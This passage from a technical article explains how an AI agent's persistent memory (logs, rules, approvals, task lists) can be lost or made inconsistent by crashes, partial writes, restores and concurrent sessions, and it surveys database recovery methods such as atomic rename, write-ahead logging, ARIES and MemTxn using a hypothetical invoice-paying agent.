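# Integrity of persistent agent memory across crashes, restores and partial writes

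## What an agent stores and when stored data counts as intact

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model reads text, outputs a request for an action such as opening a file or sending a payment, receives the result as more text, and repeats these steps until the task is finished. Many agents work for hours or return to the same job on different days, so the software around the model saves notes, task lists, approvals and files, and later adds them back to the model's input. This saved information is the agent's persistent memory.

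An agent's saved data can be incomplete or out of date. A machine may lose power halfway through writing a file, a summary may omit an important sentence, or an operator may restore yesterday's copy after today's payments have gone out. The agent then continues from whatever it reads. Database engineers have worked on crashes and partial writes for decades, and much of their theory applies to agents with little change.

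In a hypothetical example, an agent pays a small company's invoices. It has a conversation log, a memory file containing the rule "ask before paying more than $500", a task list with one line per invoice, a workspace (a folder with the invoices and a ledger), and access to an outside payment service. Invoice 17 is for $740, so the agent needs a manager's approval before it pays.

### The loop, and a model that remembers nothing

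Engineers call the software around the model a harness. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lists four jobs for the harness: running tools, managing the text the model sees, enforcing safety rules and saving the session.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same steps fit the invoice agent. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, here "pay this week's invoices", and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read the file for invoice 17". The harness runs the call, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which can take hundreds of calls for one user request. The harness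 in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, also checks after each tool result whether the text has grown past a limit. If it has, the harness compacts the text by replacing it with a shorter one.

The harness has to resend all this text because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the interface stateless and tells developers to send the full conversation every time. OpenAI likewise describes each text request as "independent and stateless". Both companies now offer to store the history on their own servers. Anthropic's version, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request, while OpenAI's conversation objects can last across sessions. The model still has to process the full history on each call, and OpenAI bills the earlier tokens as input each time.

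The model therefore has no separate memory against which to check the history it receives. Anthropic notes that earlier replies in the history need not have come from its model, Claude, and that a developer may write them. If the harness supplies a log with the last payment missing, the model has no other record of that payment.

### What the harness saves

*From Prompt to Harness* (Li, 2026) divides an agent's working material into three areas. The context is the text given to the model at one step. The tool environment covers files, processes and outside services. Persistent state keeps history and memory beyond the current request. The harness moves information between these areas. For example, a tool result reaches later requests only if the harness saves it and then selects it for the context.

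*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, gives a wider definition of "persistent state". It includes retrievable memory and the other durable records that shape what an agent does next: open commitments, permissions and consent, credentials, records of where information came from, state shared between users or agents, and conditions that trigger an action. The survey treats payments and sent messages as consequences outside the agent that should still be traceable, through the agent's records, to whatever authorised them.

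For the invoice agent, the main stores look like this:

| Store | What it holds | In the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation log | Messages, tool calls and tool results | The user's request and the payment service's replies |
| Long-term memory | Facts and rules kept across sessions | "Ask before paying more than $500" |
| Scratchpad | Working notes for the current task | "Invoice 17 may duplicate invoice 12, check" |
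| Task list | Steps and their status | Each invoice as open, awaiting approval or paid |
| Permissions and approvals | What the agent may do, and what a person has agreed to | A manager's approval of $740 for invoice 17, good for one payment |
| Workspace | Files the agent reads and changes | The invoices and the ledger |
| Tool state | What tools hold between calls | A login to the payment service and the selected bank account |

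The boundaries are often blurry in real systems. Codex has a dedicated tool for updating its plan, but the plan the model sends through it is also a tool call in the conversation. The harness enforces permissions on shell commands and also describes them in a prompt message, along with when to ask the user. Bolin explains that if the settings change partway through, Codex appends a new permissions message and leaves the old one in place. If the log then loses its last few entries, the model could see outdated permissions while the harness enforces the current ones.

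There is also the question of what to save about each item. Ding and colleagues write a stored record as

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

Here v is the value (the content itself), and a is the authority that lets it influence an action. The scope c defines where the record applies, m defines whether and how it may change, and p lists its sources. The link r connects the record to the decisions it influenced, k classifies it as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment, and τ is a timestamp. According to the paper, most memory systems represent only v explicitly. For the invoice agent, that would mean saving the sentence about $500 without recording who set the limit, for which accounts, or when. If the agent found two different limits after a crash, it would have little basis for choosing between them.

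### Files, databases and framework checkpoints

The simplest form of long-term memory is a text file. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the two kinds that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, uses. People write the CLAUDE.md files, and Claude writes notes for itself, called "auto memory". The harness loads both at the start of every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the automatic notes. A note beyond that limit can be intact on disk but missing from the model's context when the session starts.

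According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each memory in the company's hosted agent service has a path, like a file, and every change creates a version that nobody can alter. A developer can go back to an earlier version.

Other systems put memory in a database. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses SQLite, a widely used database stored in a single file. It keeps old and new versions of each fact in one table, pointers to the active versions in another, and a log of events in a third. To change a fact, the system adds a version and moves the pointer. Vector stores keep a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each piece of text, so that a search can find passages with a similar meaning. Ding and colleagues point out that deleting a memory from the main store can leave its content behind in embeddings and summaries.

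Agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) can save checkpoints, which are copies of part of an agent's state from which a run can continue. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines twelve systems that do this. LangGraph arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps, runs it in rounds called supersteps, and can resume between supersteps. CrewAI can restore a checkpoint without repeating the tasks that the checkpoint lists as complete. These checkpoints include state such as conversation history and workflow progress, but not the workspace or running processes.

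### Three layers of integrity

"Intact" can mean three things for an agent's stored data, and each asks for more than the one before.

The weakest requirement is that the file opens, the harness can parse it, and it contains what the program wrote. A task list that stops in the middle of a line fails this requirement.

The records should also agree with one another. If the task list shows invoice 17 as paid, the log should contain a receipt from the payment service, and the approval should count as used. Readable data can still be inconsistent. In one fault that Cui and colleagues inject into their database, the active pointer refers to version 3 of a fact, but the row holding version 3 is missing. The contradiction remains after the database reopens.

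The strongest requirement is that the records agree with the outside world. Whether the payment service moved $740 does not depend on what the task list shows. The outside world includes people, so the $500 rule is correct only while the company still wants it. According to Li, the basic reason this agreement breaks is that the harness updates the tool environment and its own saved state separately. A tool can change something, and the save that should have recorded the change can then fail. In the invoice agent's case, the log has no receipt, the task list shows the invoice as open, and the approval looks unused, so the three records agree with each other but are all wrong.

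Readability is the easiest property to check, followed by agreement among records and then agreement with the outside world. A harness can test readability on its own, for example with a checksum, a short number computed from the data that almost always changes if the data does. To test whether records agree, somebody has to write down the invariants, the conditions that must hold in every valid state. To test agreement with the world, the agent has to query the payment service or ask a person, and some services don't support such queries. Li notes that storing a record preserves its content but not its credibility, and recommends inspecting the outside system before repeating any action whose outcome is uncertain.

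### The four database properties

Databases group changes into transactions and promise four things about each one, known together as ACID.

- Atomicity: after a crash, either all of the transaction's changes are present or none are. The invoice agent marks invoice 17 as paid and its approval as spent in one transaction, so a crash cannot leave a paid invoice beside an approval that still looks usable.
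- Consistency: a transaction takes the data from one valid state to another, where "valid" means that every declared invariant holds. The database refuses to mark an invoice above $500 as paid if no approval refers to it.
- Isolation: transactions running at the same time do not interfere with each other, and in the strictest form the result is the same as if they had run one after another. Two copies of the agent cannot both claim invoice 17 from the task list.
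- Durability: once a transaction commits, meaning that the database has accepted it as done, its changes survive a crash. A manager's approval is still there after a power cut.

An ordinary text file provides none of these guarantees for a group of related changes, though careful code can add some of them. Hosted services also offer some. For example, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that several agents can work on one store at the same time without overwriting each other. This is only partial isolation, because two agents can avoid overwriting each other's notes and still both decide to pay the same invoice.

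Consistency depends on people more than the other ACID properties do, because a database enforces only the invariants somebody has declared. It doesn't check whether a stored sentence is true. Cui and colleagues start from this problem, writing that atomic storage "can faithfully persist a semantically invalid state". If an agent misreads a policy and saves the limit as $5,000, the database will store that wrong figure atomically and durably.

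All four ACID properties also apply only within the database. The payment service does not take part in the agent's transaction, so undoing the transaction does not return the money. ACID can keep an agent's records readable and, to the extent the declared invariants specify, consistent with each other, but keeping them consistent with the outside world requires other methods.

### What a fault in each store does to the invoice agent

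Suppose the agent has just paid invoice 17, with approval, and one store fails. If the conversation log loses the receipt, the model's context contains a request to pay but no record of payment, and the agent may pay again. If the memory file loses the $500 rule, the agent may pay the next large invoice without asking anyone. If the task list reverts to an older copy, it shows invoice 17 as open. If it marked invoice 18 as paid too early, the agent never pays that supplier. If the approval is still marked unused, it can authorize a second payment of $740. In the workspace, a half-written ledger may give the agent a wrong total or omit the entry that would have revealed a duplicate. If the payment tool restarts with its default bank account selected, an otherwise correct payment comes out of the wrong account. The payment service may also take the money and then fail to reply, so that the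 agent records the payment as failed when it went through.

### Why agents differ from ordinary programs

Several of these faults would trouble any accounting software. Agents add two difficulties of their own.

An agent's stored text acts as instruction as well as data. In an ordinary program, a $500 limit would be a number in a settings file, and if the number went missing, the program would stop with an error or use a default that a programmer had chosen. When the sentence stating the limit goes missing from an agent's memory file, nothing raises an error, and the agent behaves as if there had never been a limit. Partial damage can also go unnoticed. A settings file cut off in the middle often fails to parse, but a truncated English sentence often still makes sense. If the file ends after "Ltd", "Do not pay Harlow Ltd until they confirm the new bank account" becomes a clear instruction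 never to pay Harlow Ltd.

An agent may not follow a stored instruction even when the text is undamaged. Anthropic describes Claude Code's memory files as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that if two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. So two conflicting records, which a database might have rejected, can make the agent behave unpredictably. Anthropic advises putting any rule that must hold into settings, which the software enforces regardless of the model's output. For the invoice agent, the payment tool could reject any sum above $500 that lacks an approval. This makes enforcing the rule an ordinary database problem again, and it seems clearly right where possible. It helps less with instructions like "be careful with new suppliers", which are hard to write as code.

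The other difficulty is that an agent may act differently when it is rerun. Much recovery software restarts a program from a known point and relies on it taking the same steps. A model's output is sampled from many possible outputs, so the same starting point can lead to a different action, or to the same action in different words. Ding and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on restored agents, describe how an agent writes a slightly different request after a restore and the outside service treats it as new. The invoice agent might label its first payment "Invoice 17" and its second "Inv. 17, office chairs". A service that looks for duplicates by comparing whole requests would accept both.

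Replays of ordinary programs can also diverge from the original run, because programs read clocks and depend on networks. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, therefore treats restoring a checkpoint and replaying a finished run as separate operations, and gives a network-dependent command as an example of where a replay can diverge. The model adds variation in the choice of action.

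### How much of the research covers recovery

Ding and colleagues labelled 435 works by the operations on stored state that each deals with. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, but only 27, about 6%, have any mechanism for rollback, meaning a way to undo stored state or the decisions that followed from it. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it requires.

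The count of 27 is approximate. When a second person labelled a sample of 236 works without seeing the first set of labels, the two agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked for rollback. The count also includes three abilities: reverting a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished workflow, and reversing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment, which is the rarest. On the other hand, 171 of the works came from searches aimed at rollback, permissions, deletion and related subjects, which should have raised the count. Relabelling could not close the gap between 269 and 27.

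Ding and colleagues limit their complaint to state that an agent keeps and acts on with real consequences. The invoice agent's approvals and payment records clearly fit that description. A sceptic could object that most agent memory is disposable, and that overwriting a wrong preference is easier than rolling it back. Ding and colleagues accept this for short-lived state.

The count also stops at June 2026, and researchers have since started to close the gap in measurement. Cui and colleagues inject faults into a memory database and test whether the complete earlier set of active facts comes back. *SecondChance* restores agents to the moment just after an error and scores whether they recover. The easiest kind of rollback already exists in commercial products. Anthropic lets developers return a hosted memory to an earlier version. For the invoice agent, that would restore Monday's $500 rule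 but would not undo Tuesday's payments.

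## Writes cut short by a crash

Suppose a manager tells the invoice agent to ask before paying any new supplier, and the agent saves that rule to its memory file. The save appears to finish within milliseconds, but the new text is usually still only in the computer's working memory (RAM) then, and a power cut would erase it.

### One save, from the harness to the disk

The text of a memory write starts in the model's tool call, which the harness holds in RAM. The harness opens the memory file, often in a mode that empties it immediately, and asks the operating system to write the new text. The operating system copies the text into its page cache, an area of RAM for file contents, and returns success. It sends the cached text to the drive later, on Linux typically within about half a minute. Many drives also have a small cache, which may lose its contents too when the power fails.

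| Where the new text is | If the harness process dies | If the power fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harness's own memory | Gone | Gone |
| The page cache | Survives | Gone |
| The drive's own cache | Survives | May be gone |
| Durable storage | Survives | Survives |

When only the harness crashes, the operating system keeps running and writes the page cache to disk as usual. A crash of the operating system itself loses the contents of the page cache, much as a power cut does.

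A program that needs the text on disk immediately can flush it by calling fsync on Linux and macOS. The call is meant to return only once the data is on durable storage. Despair Labs' *fsync() after open() is an elaborate no-op* (2025) explains that this guarantee covers writes made through the same open file handle, and that the state of writes made through another handle is unknown. A harness that writes and closes the file in one step, then reopens and flushes it in the next, therefore has no guarantee that the earlier write reached durable storage.

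### Truncated, lost and reordered writes

Killing a process while it is saving a file can truncate the file. If the harness empties the old file and dies before writing the new text, the file has zero bytes. If it dies partway through writing, the file is missing its end. According to greatjourney589, in *fix(threads): write messages.jsonl atomically to prevent corruption*, editing or deleting one message in Jan, an open-source desktop assistant, made it empty the conversation's whole message file before rewriting it, so a forced exit before the rewrite finished could destroy the history.

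A lost buffered write is harder to notice. If the power fails while the text is still in the page cache, the file may be readable after the restart but lack the latest change. The invoice agent may already have told the manager that it saved the rule about new suppliers.

Writes can also reach the disk out of order, because operating systems and drives rearrange them for speed. Suppose the memory file fills three blocks and the harness overwrites all three in place. The new first block raises the approval limit from $500 to $800, the second changes the bank account for payments, and the third adds that new suppliers keep the $500 limit. If each block may or may not reach the disk before the power fails, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible results. Only the old file, with none of the changes, and the new file, with all three, are valid. The other six mix old and new blocks. If only the first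 new block reaches the disk, the agent can pay a new supplier $800 without asking for approval.

If an update consists of n block writes that can reach the drive in any order, a crash can leave 2ⁿ possible states. Only the states with none or all of the writes are valid, so 2ⁿ − 2 are invalid, or 1,022 for ten writes. Flushing after each write fixes the order. For three writes, this cuts the possible states from eight to four: no changes, the first, the first two, or all three. Two of those four still mix old and new data. A drive may also tear a block, writing only part of it, which adds more invalid states.

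In *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014) tested how well 11 widely used systems, including databases and version control software, recover from a crash during an update. Their tool ALICE recorded the file operations in an update, worked out which disk states a crash could leave, and checked whether the program recovered from each. They found 60 vulnerabilities, many with severe consequences, in which the update code was safe only if the file system behaved in a particular way. A second tool, BOB, showed that this behaviour varied widely among six Linux file systems, so a program that is safe on one may lose data on another.

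The 60 are ways that software from 2014 could fail, not failures that users suffered. Still, the study included SQLite and PostgreSQL, whose developers had worked on crash recovery for years. An agent harness that saves its memory with an ordinary file write has much less protection.

### Replacing a file in one step

The standard remedy for a single file is to leave the old version alone until a complete new one is ready.

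1. Write the whole new text to a temporary file in the same directory.
2. Flush the temporary file.
3. Rename it to the name of the real file, replacing the old version.
4. Flush the directory, which is where the file system records names.

The rename is atomic on the usual Linux and macOS file systems, so a reader finds either the complete old file or the complete new one. A crash during step 1 or 2 leaves the old file in place, perhaps with a stray temporary file beside it. A crash between steps 3 and 4 leaves either the old file or the new one.

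Without the flush in step 2, the rename may reach the disk before the text does, leaving an empty file under the real name and the old version gone. Without the flush in step 4, a power cut may bring back the old file after the agent has reported the new rule as saved.

The method also depends on the operating system and where the file is stored. *fsatomic* (2026), a code library for such writes, warns that renaming over an existing file is not atomic on Windows, so the library first moves the old file to a backup name. If a crash interrupts this process, the next program to start may have to read the backup. Network drives and cloud-synced folders also cause problems. In June 2026, Anthropic's *v2.1.181*, a set of release notes for Claude Code, listed a fix for edits that had left empty or truncated files there.

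OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, applied the same idea to the files that hold an agent's instructions and identity. As of *v2026.9.2*, a new file of this kind appears only after a complete write, so a full disk during setup no longer leaves a truncated one. The method needs a file system that supports hard links, which are additional names for one file. Users still have to repair any files that an earlier version truncated.

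Atomic replacement protects one file at a time, so a crash between two saves can still leave the task list and the approvals file inconsistent with each other.

### When the flush itself fails

A flush can return an error, for example because the drive has a bad block. If the program retries the flush, the second attempt can return success even though the data is still missing from the disk.

Rebello, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, studied failed flushes on three Linux file systems, ext4, XFS and Btrfs. After a failed flush, all three marked the affected cached pages as clean, meaning that the operating system no longer treated them as needing to be written, so a repeated flush did not write them. The file systems differed in what the cached pages contained afterwards and in how they reported the failure.

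Rebello and colleagues then tested five widely used applications: PostgreSQL, LMDB, LevelDB, SQLite and Redis. The applications used many strategies for handling a failed flush, but none was sufficient. A recurring problem was that recovery code read from the page cache, where it could find the new text and treat it as safely stored. The text could then be lost when the operating system dropped the page.

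Some of the study's simulated failures may be unrealistic, such as an LMDB flush that returns an error although its single-page write succeeded. The main finding does not depend on that case, and database developers had already acted on the problem. PostgreSQL now stops after a failed flush and recovers from its log instead of retrying. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors* page lists similar changes in the storage engines of MySQL and MongoDB.

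The safest response for a harness is to leave the old memory file in place, write a fresh temporary file, and tell the model that the save has not succeeded. Some harnesses have ignored write errors. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), until April 2026 Claude Code silently ignored failures to write the conversation transcript, such as those caused by a full disk. The first fix logged these failures, and a later release, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*, added warnings visible to the user.

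### Checksums and version numbers

A harness can store a checksum with each memory file and recompute it when reading the file. A common 32-bit checksum misses random damage about once in four billion cases. Checksums are most useful for plain-text notes, because a truncated note can still look complete.

Checksums are more useful when the harness keeps two copies of the memory, each with a version number. At each save, the harness overwrites the older copy and gives it the next version number. After a crash, it loads the newest copy whose checksum matches. If the crash damaged version 8, it loads version 7.

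A checksum can detect damage but cannot repair it. An old file also passes the check because its text and checksum still match. The harness needs a separate record of the latest version to detect that it has loaded version 7 after saving version 8. The text and checksum will also match if the text was already incomplete when the harness computed the checksum. Claude Code had a related problem with MEMORY.md, the index file for its automatic notes. A write could push the file past its size limit and lose the excess without warning. Since July 2026, such a write has produced an error, according to Anthropic's release notes.

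### Write-ahead logs and ARIES

Rewriting a whole file for each change is slow when the file is large. Databases instead append a description of each change to a write-ahead log and flush the log to disk before writing the changed data there. A log entry can contain the new value, so recovery can redo a missing change, and the old value, so recovery can undo an unfinished one.

Recovery after a crash can depend on the order in which writes reach the disk. The University of Washington's notes on *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* use the example of a program that saves the old contents of two blocks to a log and then overwrites the blocks. If the system reorders those writes, a new block can reach the disk before the log does, and a crash at that point leaves recovery with no old contents to restore. Flushing the log to disk before overwriting the blocks prevents this. A checksum on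 each log entry makes it possible to detect entries that were only partly written.

Mohan, Haderle and colleagues (1992), in *ARIES*, set out a recovery method that many databases still follow in some form. Every log entry has a number, and every page of data carries the number of the last entry applied to it. Suppose the invoice agent's memory is in such a database and the log ends like this:

| Number | Log entry |
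| --- | --- |
| 10 | Edit A: approval limit on page 1, from $500 to $800 |
| 11 | Edit B: payment account on page 2, from Main to Reserve |
| 12 | Edit A commits |

Then the power fails. On disk, page 1 still has the $500 limit and carries the number 5. Page 2 reached the disk early, so it already names the Reserve account and carries the number 11. The disk therefore lacks the committed change but contains the uncommitted one. ARIES repairs both pages in three passes.

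1. Analysis: the database reads the log and finds that edit A committed and edit B did not.
2. Redo: it goes forward through the log and applies each entry whose number is higher than the page's. Entry 10 is higher than 5, so page 1 gets the $800 limit. Page 2 already carries 11, so the database skips entry 11.
3. Undo: it goes backward through the unfinished edits. It restores Main on page 2 and logs that reversal as entry 13.

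The redo pass repeats both committed and unfinished edits to return the database to its exact state at the time of the crash, and only then does undoing begin. Recovery logs each reversal, so if the power fails again during recovery, the next attempt can use the log to identify the reversals already made.

Agent developers rarely need to write any of this themselves, because SQLite and other databases include a recovery log. OpenClaw, for instance, now keeps sessions in a SQLite database for each agent and imports its older JSON session files.

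A write-ahead log protects only the data that the database manages, not a memory file stored beside the database. The log also depends on flushes that work, and the databases that Rebello and colleagues tested had logs too. In one common configuration, SQLite skips the flush at each commit for speed, so a power cut can remove the most recent commits without damaging the rest.

### Two sessions writing one file

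Many people run several agent sessions at once, often with shared files. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code users on Windows began seeing errors about a configuration file, .claude.json, that ended too early. IsDown's *Claude Code showing "JSON Parse error* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notices, attributes the errors to sessions competing to write the file, starting with version 2.1.59. Anthropic released a fix, version 2.1.61, the same day. One user with two sessions open had counted 16 corrupted copies in about an hour. Each time, Claude Code detected the damage and loaded a backup, which lacked anything saved after the backup was made.

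The program already had code to replace files atomically. An outside developer, 4RH1T3CT0R7, decompiled it and reported in *RFC* that when the rename failed on Windows, the program emptied the file and rewrote it directly. When it could not obtain the lock meant to let only one session write at a time, it wrote without one. Both fallbacks removed the protection exactly when sessions were competing. The developer proposed retrying the safe method and writing less often, since 74 places in the code could trigger a save. The project closed the proposal without merging it. This account of the cause fits the symptoms, but Anthropic's notices do not confirm it.

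A complete write can also erase data from an earlier one. If two sessions read the same memory file, add a rule each and save the whole file, the second save erases the first session's rule. The file is still readable, and its checksum matches. In *I Ran 3 Claude Code Sessions in Parallel for 8 Hours*, Imoto describes giving each session its own copy of the code but finding that they still shared memory. The sessions silently overwrote each other's context twice, and redoing work cost about $47. This is one person's account, but databases have the same problem, called a lost update, and use locks and version checks to prevent it.

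### Intact files that the agent no longer finds

Some reports of lost history involve a damaged index. After an abrupt restart in April 2026, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, found about 35 sessions missing from the sidebar. According to *Session history permanently destroyed after unclean shutdown* (2026), all the conversation files were still on disk. The user first blamed an empty index in a local database, then found that the sidebar did not use it and concluded that another component had probably lost its list. The user asked for a command to rebuild the list from the files.

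portaconv's *Stale sessions-index.json after ungraceful WSL shutdown* (2026) describes a similar fault in Claude Code, where the index was out of date and the transcripts were intact. Indexes are good candidates for rebuilding because they contain little that the files do not. The agent's rules and approvals usually have no second source.

Cleanup code can cause data loss without a crash. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.228~v2.1.229 Major Updates* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic fixed a cleanup routine for old sessions that had been deleting a project's memory files. The June release notes for Claude Code also list a fix for idle sessions that lost their history when another session deleted old transcripts. At the next start, a harness may be unable to distinguish such a deletion from a new installation.

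### What the harness does at the next start

When a harness can't read a file, it can stop, skip the damaged part, load an older copy or start with nothing. Current agents have done all four, often without anyone having chosen that behaviour.

An invoice agent that fails to start is inconvenient but safe, because it pays nobody. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, one truncated message file could keep a whole session from opening. The user pedrohnas0 proposed skipping unreadable files and tested the change by cutting a file to zero bytes. The session opened without the damaged part, but the project closed the proposal in April 2026 for inactivity. Changelogs-info lists a similar fix for Claude Code, which skips a transcript line corrupted by an unclean shutdown. Skipping is reasonable for ordinary conversation but risky if the line was a payment receipt, so the harness should at least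 tell the model that a record is missing.

An older copy usually contains most of the rules. The harness should make that copy before it changes the main file and check that the copy is readable, because a backup made after the damage may contain only damaged data. It should also report the copy's age so that someone can restore changes made since then.

Starting with an empty memory is the most dangerous choice when the file held rules. New agents normally have empty memories, so nothing looks wrong. Most stored rules restrict what the agent may do, so losing them leaves it freer to act. If the invoice agent then saves a note about a supplier, the file becomes valid again, with no trace of the $500 rule.

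The coding agent Pi had a version of this fault. A user left a stray comma in the settings file, and at the next start Pi overwrote the whole file, according to a bug report reproduced on Traces, a site that hosts records of coding-agent sessions. The developer fixed the bug. Another record on Traces describes a change that makes Pi truncate an empty or corrupted session file and write a new header. This gets the session working again but destroys any text that could have been recovered from a partly damaged file.

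Rules that software enforces can disappear in the same way. Before April 2026, Claude Code ignored its entire settings file if the section defining hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) contained one unrecognised name. That file can also contain permission rules, and it is where Anthropic tells users to put rules that must be enforced. Monitoring is also vulnerable. The bug fix *fix(usage-log): write via temp file and atomic rename to prevent corruption* concerns an agent whose usage log could stop permanently after one interrupted write, because the code discarded the resulting error.

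A harness can avoid the silent reset by distinguishing a missing memory file from an unreadable one, and by recording elsewhere that the file should exist. If the file is then missing or damaged, the harness can rename any remains, load the last good copy, and block payments until a person has confirmed the rules.

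## Memory updates that span several records or several writers

Many memory systems spread a single fact over several records, so an update can be incomplete even if every write so far has succeeded. When two agents share a memory, one can also read or overwrite the other's unfinished update.

### One fact in four records

A manager lowers an invoice agent's approval limit from $500 to $300. The memory system adds a new version of the rule, moves the pointer to the current version, updates the rule's entry in the search index, and appends the change to an event log. A crash can happen between any two of these writes.

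| Last write before the crash | What the agent finds afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| New version | The pointer and the search both still lead to $500 |
| Pointer | A direct lookup gives $300, but a search gives $500 |
| Search entry | Both give $300, but the log lacks the change, so rebuilding the memory from the log brings back $500 |
| Event log | All four records agree |

If only the first write completes, the agent keeps the old rule. The next two cases are harder to notice because each record is readable and has a matching checksum, even though the records disagree. The harness can find the fault only by comparing records, for example by checking that the pointer and the search entry lead to the same version.

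A database that holds all four records can group the writes into one transaction. But many memory systems use several stores. Mem0, an open-source memory library, keeps memories in one vector collection, the people and things they mention (entities) in another, and recent messages in SQLite. Its release notes, *SDK & Tools*, list several June 2026 fixes for half-done updates that could happen without a crash. A bulk deletion could stop at the first error after deleting only some of the memories. Overlapping operations during a deletion could corrupt the links between entities and memories. One reset cleared the history table but left old messages behind, and another missed the entity collection.

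A month earlier, Mem0 had added an option to delete a memory together with the older ones it replaced, so that they don't resurface. Without a similar option, deleting the invoice agent's $300 limit could bring back the earlier $500 limit.

When no single transaction can cover all the stores, it helps to treat one of them as the authority. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping an unchangeable record of source events, separate from the summaries, profiles and facts that software extracts from it. After a crash, the harness can rebuild any of these from that record.

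### Complete writes of wrong or unfinished beliefs

Even when one transaction covers all four records, it will still store a misread limit or a belief that the agent hasn't finished forming. For example, the agent might save a new bank account number for Harlow Ltd, intending to add "unconfirmed" in the next step, and crash before doing so. The database treats the first save as complete because the agent never specified that a second one belonged with it.

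A memory system therefore needs to check beliefs before storing them and to roll back when a check has missed an error. MemTxn, which Cui and colleagues published in July 2026, attempts both.

### How MemTxn restores an earlier state

Cui and colleagues write their memory database at time t, with its versions, pointers and event log, as

Sₜ = (Vₜ, Aₜ, Jₜ)

The system only ever adds to the versions in V. A, the active-version map, holds the pointer for each key, such as "approval limit". The journal J records planned recoveries as well as events. The agent works from the versions that A points to, so putting back an earlier A puts back the earlier memory. Recovery works like this:

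1. Before an update, the system saves a copy of the whole map and a note, called a recovery intent, that the update is pending.
2. It carries out the update.
3. It closes and reopens the database, so that any fault still present is one that reached the disk.
4. If an outside detector has reported a fault, the system puts the saved map back in a single transaction. The same transaction labels the displaced versions as rolled back and logs the repair.
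5. It reopens the database and checks the result. The map must match the saved copy, every pointer must lead to an existing version of the right fact, and replaying the event log must produce the same map.

Restoring the whole map works even when the system doesn't know which keys the fault damaged. Suppose an update to the approval limit also wrongly changes the pointers for the payment account and for Harlow Ltd's status. Undoing only the change to the approval limit would leave the other two pointers wrong, while restoring the whole map corrects all three. This requires a copy of the map for each update. The copy grows with the number of facts, but it contains only version identifiers, not the text.

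Cui and colleagues tested recovery on 68 histories from two benchmarks of long conversations, 58 from LongMemEval-S and 10 from LoCoMo, by injecting four classes of fault. In the hardest setting, the fault affected 16 of the memory's 64 active keys. MemTxn had no failures in 272 runs, and neither did a comparison system that was given a list of the affected keys. A simpler method, which undid only the key the update was meant to change, failed all 136 runs in which the update was partly committed or the event log diverged from the data.

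MemTxn's perfect score mostly confirms that the code follows the design, since an intact copy of the whole map should restore everything in it. The failures of single-key undo are more informative because they show that a common way of reverting a memory leaves a mix of old and new facts whenever an update changes more than its obvious key.

Cui and colleagues state that recovery requires something outside MemTxn to notice the fault and start the process, and that the saved map and intent must be intact. The design doesn't cover physical loss of the storage, a further fault during recovery, or several agents writing at once. With two agents, restoring the whole map could erase a correct change that the second agent made after the map was saved.

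### Testing a new fact against its source

MemTxn checks new facts with Ordered PatchTest, which doesn't use a language model. Each proposed fact must come with a quotation from its source. The test checks that the quotation occurs in the source and that every word of the proposed value appears in the quotation in the same order. If the source reads "ask before paying more than $500", the test rejects "ask before paying more than $5,000" because the source doesn't contain that figure. It also rejects "do not ask before paying more than $500" because the source doesn't contain "do not".

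In an experiment with 12 source items that were not used to design the test, the test accepted all 60 supported facts and rejected all 179 altered ones. A test that only measured the share of matching words accepted all 179 altered facts at its standard setting and 64 after tuning. A language model used as a judge accepted 72 altered facts and rejected three supported ones.

Cui and colleagues made the 179 altered facts by inserting a negation, swapping in words from outside the source, or reordering words. The rule excludes exactly these changes but allows words to be left out. Given the source "Do not pay Harlow Ltd until they confirm the new bank account", the rule as written would accept "pay Harlow Ltd", since those words appear in the source in that order. It would also reject an accurate paraphrase. The test is therefore a low-compute defence against invented details, but it can miss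 truncation, which is the fault a crash is most likely to cause.

### Two copies of the invoice agent

If the company runs two copies of the agent, A and B, with one shared memory and no isolation between them, two faults can occur.

In a dirty read, one agent uses another's unfinished work. Copy A receives a letter with a new account number for Harlow Ltd, saves the number as a draft and starts to verify it. Copy B finds the number and pays $740 to that account. Copy A then discovers that the letter is a fraud and deletes the draft, which corrects the memory but does not reverse the payment.

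In a late stale write, old information arrives after new information:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:00 | Copy A reads the $500 limit and starts to write a summary of the payment rules |
| 10:01 | The manager lowers the limit to $300, and copy B saves the change |
| 10:02 | Copy A saves its summary, which gives the limit as $500 |

The newest record now contains the oldest information, so an agent that trusts it will pay a $400 invoice without asking. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency control for agents, describes a similar fault among agents that exchange messages, in which one agent reads a plan, another corrects it, and the first keeps acting on the old version.

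Updates that span several records or several writers also cause problems in ordinary databases. Conflicts between writers are more likely with agents because a model can take seconds or minutes between reading a record and writing its conclusion, and another writer can change the record in that time.

### Khan's consistency levels

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the late stale write a precise definition under the name "stale generation". Agent i reads a record at time rᵢ and saves its result at time wᵢ, while another agent j writes to the same record at time wⱼ. The fault occurs when

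rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ

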